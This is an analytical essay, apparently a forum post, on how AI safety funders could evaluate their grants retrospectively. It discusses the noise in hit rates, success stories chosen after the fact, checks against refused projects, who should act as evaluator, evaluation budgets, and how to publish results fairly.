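| One | 37% | 23% | $435,000 |
| Two | 22% | 28% | $870,000 |
| Three or more | 11% | 41% | $1.3 million or more |

Almost a third of the time, the reviewer would decide that a good fund had achieved nothing. About one time in ten, the reviewer would value the same fund at more than two and a half times its true worth. Sempere calculated the share of the real fund's grants that met expectations, but that measure doesn't help much here because it counts a modest success and an enormous one equally.

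Real hits also vary in size, so the total may depend mostly on one of them. In the estimate where GovAI accounted for 71% of the value, halving GovAI's value would cut the nine grants' total by more than a third, while an error in any of the seven smallest would hardly matter. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the few largest claimed results, and report the total with and without the biggest one.

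### Skill and luck

Suppose two grantmakers have made 23 grants each. One picks hits 10% of the time and the other 5%, so the first is twice as good. The better grantmaker will have more hits only 64% of the time, they will tie 19% of the time, and the worse one will be ahead 17% of the time. To tell them apart reliably, a funder would need more than 400 grants from each, as with the advocates and their campaigns.

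Even a small record provides some evidence. If a funder thought a grantmaker equally likely to have a 5% or a 10% hit rate, 23 grants without a hit should raise the probability of the 5% rate to 78%. That justifies reading the grantmaker's old recommendations more carefully, but it is weak grounds for firing them.

Luck also makes some grantmakers look exceptional. If 40 grantmakers made 23 grants each, and every grant had a 5% chance of being a hit, about four of them would have three or more hits. Those four would probably get larger budgets and invitations to explain their method, and they might sincerely believe that it works.

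Predictions about ordinary progress provide more data, because one grant can have five of them and most resolve within a few years. They can show that a grantmaker understands grantees and doesn't exaggerate. But someone could be good at predicting whether a group will hire on time and still be unable to tell which group will matter, so these predictions are evidence about only part of a grantmaker's job.

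### Success stories chosen afterwards

Funders seldom present a random sample of their grants. Manifund's review of its regranting programme opens with three "awesome" grants, one of which was the first funding for Timaeus. Another was $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. ChinaTalk's Substack audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000, and it was covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before the company alarmed Western investors in January 2025. That is a good result for the money, but no one had said beforehand that the grant would be judged on early coverage of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had stayed obscure, Manifund could have cited another story that ChinaTalk covered well.

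The third was $9,000 towards a 2024 overview of technical safety research. The overview got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and one of the two regrantors who funded it was less enthusiastic about the grant than Manifund's reviewer. To Manifund's credit, the review mentions this. The reviewer, who had recently joined the staff, called the judgements "low-confidence hot takes".

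Three good stories don't establish a hit rate, because Manifund's 331 regrants would include about three hits even if the rate were only 1%. Someone outside Manifund could investigate 20 regrants chosen at random as thoroughly as the three favourites. At a 1% hit rate, that sample would probably contain no hits, but unlike the favourites, it would show what a typical grant achieved.

### Harmful grants

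Counting hits also treats a harmful grant the same as one that achieved nothing. A fund with one hit worth 100 units and one grant that did 150 units of damage has made the world worse, but it has the same hit rate as a fund with one hit and one harmless failure. Damage can be heavy-tailed too, so a sample of 23 may miss the worst of it just as easily.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard it can be to calculate a grant's value. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a critic of the grant compares AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs perhaps $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If the grant had been OpenAI's only money, it would have bought 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But if OpenAI could also use the $1 billion that other backers had offered, the grant barely raised the odds,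 because a breakthrough was already almost certain. A defender of the grant rejects the analogy, arguing that investors in such labs respond to smaller milestones along the way.

A small increase in the chance of a very large harm can outweigh several ordinary successes. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, and whether the partnership was helping it become one. Neither question directly addresses how much harm the grant itself might have done. A funder could add a question about that harm and have someone who opposed the grant answer it.

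### Checking the grants that were refused

A funder can test Wildeford's worry about giving at random directly by looking at the projects it turned down. If they do as well as the ones it funded, its judgement is adding nothing. Most refused projects never get a fair chance because they have no money, so the best comparison is with those that another funder later funded. If 8 of a funder's 100 grants became hits, compared with 7 of 100 projects that it refused and others funded, it would have little evidence of skill. If only 1 of those refused projects had become a hit, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

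The comparison is somewhat unfair to the funder, since the projects that found money elsewhere are probably the best of those it refused. The number of missed hits can also mislead on its own. A funder could avoid missing any by approving everything, but it might then waste a great deal of money on failures. Refusals can also be among a funder's best decisions. If it turned down a campaign that went ahead anyway and provoked a political backlash, its record should include that refusal, even though the refusal produced no results to report.

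The data for such a check already exist in some places. The grantmaking.ai round in the summer of 2026 turned down 548 of its 581 applications, and most of the applications are public. In 2028 anyone could look up what became of a sample of them.

Whoever judges the projects will know which ones the funder chose, and may see more merit in those. To avoid a similar problem, Wildeford and a colleague planned to rank 40 foundation grants from descriptions given in shuffled order without the funders' names, and to learn who had funded each only afterwards. A safety funder could give two outside specialists 20 of its own projects and 20 that it had rejected, all described in the same way, and count how many of its choices they put in the top half. If the funder chose no better than chance, about ten of its 20 projects would be there.

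## Who should evaluate, at what cost, and what to publish

A blind comparison like that needs specialists who know AI safety well but have no ties to the funder, and few people fit that description. In practice a funder has to choose among evaluators who each lack something:

| Evaluator | Knows | May hide or miss |
|---|---|---|
| The grantmaker | The application, the reasons for paying, confidential results | Their own mistakes and those of friends |
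| The grantee | What happened day by day | Failures that could cost the next grant |
| A paid outsider | How to design a study | Confidential results, and criticism that could cost the next contract |
| An unpaid critic | What is public, sometimes also how the funder treats applicants | Successes that would weaken the complaint |
| An AI tool | Thousands of public pages | Whatever isn't online, and exaggeration in what is |

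Combining them can be cheap. For the 2026 audit of training programmes, the evaluator used AI to search for the programmes' published results, then checked every figure against the original page. A forum user suggested that funds automatically send grantees a form showing what they wrote in their application, ask how much of it they achieved, and have a person check a random sample of the answers. Another user doubted that this would make self-assessments trustworthy, but thought it might be better than nothing. I think it would be much better than nothing, as long as grantees know about the checks in advance.

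### Does the evaluator need to know AI safety?

The audit started an argument about who should evaluate grants, between people with evaluation experience and Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS. Kidd wrote that an independent analysis isn't necessarily better than the detailed ones that Coefficient Giving carries out and doesn't publish. He argued that the main benefit of safety work is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that substitutes such as job placements may be highly misleading. In his view, judging the work takes a detailed understanding of new lines of research and of how AI is likely to develop, and Coefficient Giving employs most of the best people for this. He gave the example of RLHF, where people dispute whether the research did good or harm, and an accurate count of papers and citations wouldn't settle the question.

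One critic replied that AI safety grantees often claim their field is too unusual for the normal rules, and that people in other fields almost universally prefer independent analyses to in-house ones. The critic also pointed out that Coefficient Giving's job is to find the best available grants, which is different from measuring what an organisation has changed. GiveWell also chooses grants, but it relies on measurement specialists to find out what a health programme achieved. Another critic said that few people in AI safety have any training in impact analysis, and that a funder's criteria could be as complex as it liked, provided it settled them before the study began.

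Kidd then said he would prefer an independent analysis if a capable team did it, but he doubted that anyone could hire such a team while funders were struggling to fill their own posts. He said he would pay for a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if he didn't have a conflict of interest. He has several, since he also gives out money as a Manifund regrantor and advises or sits on the boards of other groups in the field. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists two donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totalling more than $15 million. Kidd is therefore praising the investigations of a funder that judged his own organisation favourably. He may still be right about their quality, but outsiders can't check.

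Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different questions. An evaluator doesn't need to know about AI to find out how many alumni answered a survey or what a programme cost per job. Someone new to the field wrote the audit and found gaps in these basics. Judging whether the alumni's research is any good does take expertise. A general evaluator could run the study and pay two or three specialists to judge the research, which would take far less of the specialists' time than running the whole study.

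Kidd's argument is also a reason to doubt the experts he trusts. If nobody can see whether safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, grantmakers seldom find out which of their judgements were wrong. Ten years of experience could then make a grantmaker much more confident but only slightly more accurate.

### Outside scrutiny of two funds

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that the fund was working on retrospective evaluations, especially of grants for newcomers to build skills, and wanted outside groups to do most of them to reduce bias. In 2024 a manager said the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better solution. No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

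The manager didn't say what was wrong with it. The evaluators may have misunderstood the technical work, as Kidd would predict, or reached conclusions the fund disliked. A funder can avoid this suspicion by promising, before the evaluation starts, to publish the result with any objections of its own.

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that it should record more and better reasoning for its grants and answer applicants faster. Giving What We Can recommended both this fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is run by Longview Philanthropy, a group that mainly advises major donors. It found no clear reason to prefer one fund over the other.

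In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) acknowledges the limits of Giving What We Can's evaluation of Longview. Giving What We Can started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and wrote the fund's grant reports until partway through the evaluation. The evaluators had no deep expertise in the subject. They saw the full reasoning for only some of the grants, and only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a project but not funded it. They spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

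In that time Townsend could establish that Longview had a sensible process and generally followed it. He judged the grants "plausibly highly cost-effective", which is a much weaker conclusion than knowing that they had worked. He also noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, and more researcher-days wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) evaluated neither fund in its 2024 and 2025 rounds. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists both among the next priorities, but in 2026 both funds announced that they were closing. By then, recommendations based on about two weeks' work per fund had guided donors for almost three years. GWWC approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk projects that year, and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready for an evaluation. The new Transformative AI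 Fund has agreed to be evaluated in early 2027. The evaluation should show how the fund chooses its grants, but few of those grants will have had time to produce results.

### The charge of informal methods

In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published an essay accusing AI safety funders of choosing grants by intuition. He was not neutral, because five of them had refused to fund his group, which had ceased operations. But he quoted several of their replies at length, and none of those contained a score or a benchmark. He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where independent judges scored every application against published criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He also looked up the staff of the five funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants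 who had made grants at a conventional foundation.

The essay's author asked some grantmakers about formal criteria and included their answers. A Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any functional fund in the world had them. The fund did score applications from −5 to +5, but it had no written list of what earned a point. Someone else from the fund said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess. Another grantmaker worried that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocates would schedule hundreds of useless ones. To address this, he would also score the quality of meetings and let grantmakers overrule the total score if they explain why.

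Writing down criteria can also expose disagreements between evaluators. In the discussion of the audit, a manager from industry described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and their final scores didn't show this. Before the next round, they wrote down their criteria and agreed how much each one mattered, a discussion the manager found more useful than the scores.

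The essay is better evidence of what funders tell applicants than of how they make decisions. Townsend read Longview's internal documents in 2023 and saw a standard template for investigating grants. The template covered, among other things, how the project was supposed to work, what harm it might do and whether another funder would pay. Longview's method was therefore less informal than its short rejection email suggested. If Kidd is right about MATS, Coefficient Giving also investigates some grantees closely. But a rejected applicant can't correct factual mistakes in an investigation they never see, and an outside evaluator can't learn from it.

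### What 2% of the money would buy

In the 2024 discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund, one commenter proposed spending about 2% of grant money on outside evaluation. For a fund giving $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 for three years of grants, which the commenter thought would pay a very competent person for four to six months. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size, such a fund would make about 70 grants in three years. Five months of work is roughly 800 hours, or 11 hours per grant, compared with 2.6 to 4.9 hours in Sempere's experiment on relative values.

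Eleven hours per grant is enough to search for results, question the grantee and contact one person who used the work, but not to trace influence inside a company. Since a few grants probably account for most of the value, I would divide the time unequally. Two hours on each of the 70 grants would leave 660 hours, or 66 each for ten of them. Five of those ten could be the grants with the largest claimed successes, and the other five could be chosen at random.

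The same rate of pay, $12,000 a month, gives very different results for funders of different sizes:

| Funder and period | Grants | 2% | Evaluator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2022–26 | $3.5M | $70,000 | 6 months |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–26 | $35M | $700,000 | 5 years |
| All of Longview's giving, 2025 | $50M | $1M | 7 years |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 (expected) | $1B | $20M | 139 years |

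The first and third figures for grants are minimums. They come from Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* and *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, respectively. For the Emerging Challenges Fund, 2% would have paid for one decent review in four years. A fund that small would do better to share an evaluator with other funds. Longview as a whole could employ seven people, who would have about seven weeks for each of the 50 or so projects it supported in 2025.

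The rule stops making sense for Coefficient Giving, which would have to employ 139 evaluators for a year. Hazell thinks at most 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. A tenth of a percent would still pay for seven evaluators. Specialists who could work at an AI company would cost more than $12,000 a month. A large funder can afford that, but would have much more trouble finding them. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* counts only nine publicly accessible charity evaluators and grantmakers with at least three full-time staff, across all causes.

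Some funders already pay about this much for help in choosing grants. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, charges a 3% platform fee plus a 2% fee for evaluators, who rank projects before any money is given out. The platform expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, so the evaluator fee could be $300,000 to $500,000. If advice on which grants to make is worth 2%, spending a similar amount to find out whether the advice was good isn't excessive.

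### When a retrospective is worth its price

A percentage is a convenient way to set a budget, but the value of a particular study depends on what the funder might do differently afterwards:

value of the study = chance it changes the decision × money moved × gain per dollar moved

Suppose a funder is about to renew a $2 million training programme and could commission a study for $30,000. If the study found poor results, the funder would move the money to something that does 50 cents more good per dollar. The study pays for itself if it has more than a 3% chance of changing the decision, because 0.03 × $2,000,000 × 0.5 = $30,000. For a $100,000 renewal, the chance would have to exceed 60%, and the funder should probably ask a few questions by email instead.

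By this standard, the field's largest grant renewals deserve much more scrutiny than is publicly visible. Kairos raised $50 million after publishing what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. Coefficient Giving may have investigated much more thoroughly in private. Even a $100,000 study would have been worth paying for if it had a 0.4% chance of moving the $50 million to something 50% better, or a 2% chance of moving it to something 10% better.

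A thorough study of one six-month salary grant is rarely worth the money, because there is no renewal to reconsider. A study of 70 could change how much a fund spends on such grants next year and influence who makes them. It would take far too many grants to tell a good grantmaker from a mediocre one by counting big successes, but an evaluator can quickly notice that a grantmaker keeps no records or repeats grantees' claims without checking them.

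An evaluation can affect a grant's renewal only if it finishes before the decision, and it wastes everyone's time if the funder would ignore it. It helps to write down beforehand which findings would lead to a smaller grant or none. Giving What We Can did something similar, starting each evaluation by identifying the questions that would decide its recommendation and asking the organisation being evaluated to comment on them. It stopped evaluating the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, when finishing no longer seemed worthwhile.

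One commenter on the audit thought that young organisations shouldn't measure their impact at all, and should instead pick a short-term performance measure and hire a talented manager to improve the programme. That may be good advice for a bootcamp with 15 participants and no large grant at stake, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more bootcamps.

The formula leaves out the benefit to everyone else. A study that confirms Coefficient Giving's decision to renew a programme saves Coefficient Giving nothing, but it might stop three smaller donors from paying for their own investigations, or persuade a fourth to give, provided they can read it.

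### Publishing results without punishing failure

The newcomer with six months' salary might spend it on an idea that doesn't work. The grant may still have been a good bet, and she may have reported the failure honestly. If the fund publishes her name beside the words "not successful", future employers will find it when they search for her. Other applicants will notice, and some will propose safer projects or describe their failures more vaguely. The fund would then know less about its own grants than before it began publishing.

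Secrecy also has drawbacks. Another funder may pay someone else to try the same idea, donors can't compare funds, and applicants can't tell which fellowships are worth their time.

Anonymous totals are the easiest compromise. The Transformative AI Fund will break down its grants by subject and size in quarterly reports, and EA Funds says that private grants will appear only in those totals. The fund will also describe some representative grants, which it should pick at random, or readers will suspect that they are the best ones.

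A funder can be candid about its own mistakes even when it publishes only totals. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) admits that its staff saw a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications and then received 474. It also estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but readers can't tell where that number comes from without figures for individual grants. Totals for small groups can also reveal individual results. If a fund says that one of its two video game grants failed, anyone who knows the field can guess which.

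Thinly disguising people's identities doesn't work either. The 2025 essay called grantmakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" because its author didn't mean to criticise individuals, but it linked each label to a document identifying the person.

Funders could also use the application form to ask whether they may publish a named evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund asked applicants whether it could share their applications with other funders, and when it closed, it passed the ones with permission to Lightcone Commons. As with consent to career tracking, applicants should answer before the funding decision, and their answer shouldn't affect it.

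Some funders tell selected readers more than they publish. Longview's private funds offer major donors "enhanced reporting and confidential insights", according to the forum entry *Longview Philanthropy*. This protects grantees but leaves out small donors, who are the least able to investigate for themselves. Giving What We Can's researchers, acting partly on those donors' behalf, read confidential documents and published their conclusions, though Townsend conceded that readers would still have to trust the researchers' judgement to a significant extent.

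The case for privacy is much weaker for large organisations, because they have the staff and communications budget to answer criticism and their results affect far more money. In the discussion of the audit, someone who has estimated the cost-effectiveness of safety projects for Manifund wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its internal analyses of grants above $10 million. The July 2025 donation to MATS would qualify by itself. I would set the threshold lower, at perhaps $1 million, and remove details that could endanger confidential policy work.

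Below the line, a fund could report on individuals only in totals unless they had agreed to more. Above it, the organisation should see a draft, correct any errors and add a reply. The fund should also publish the chance of success it wrote down before paying, because a failed project looks much less like a scandal if the funder had given it a one in five chance.
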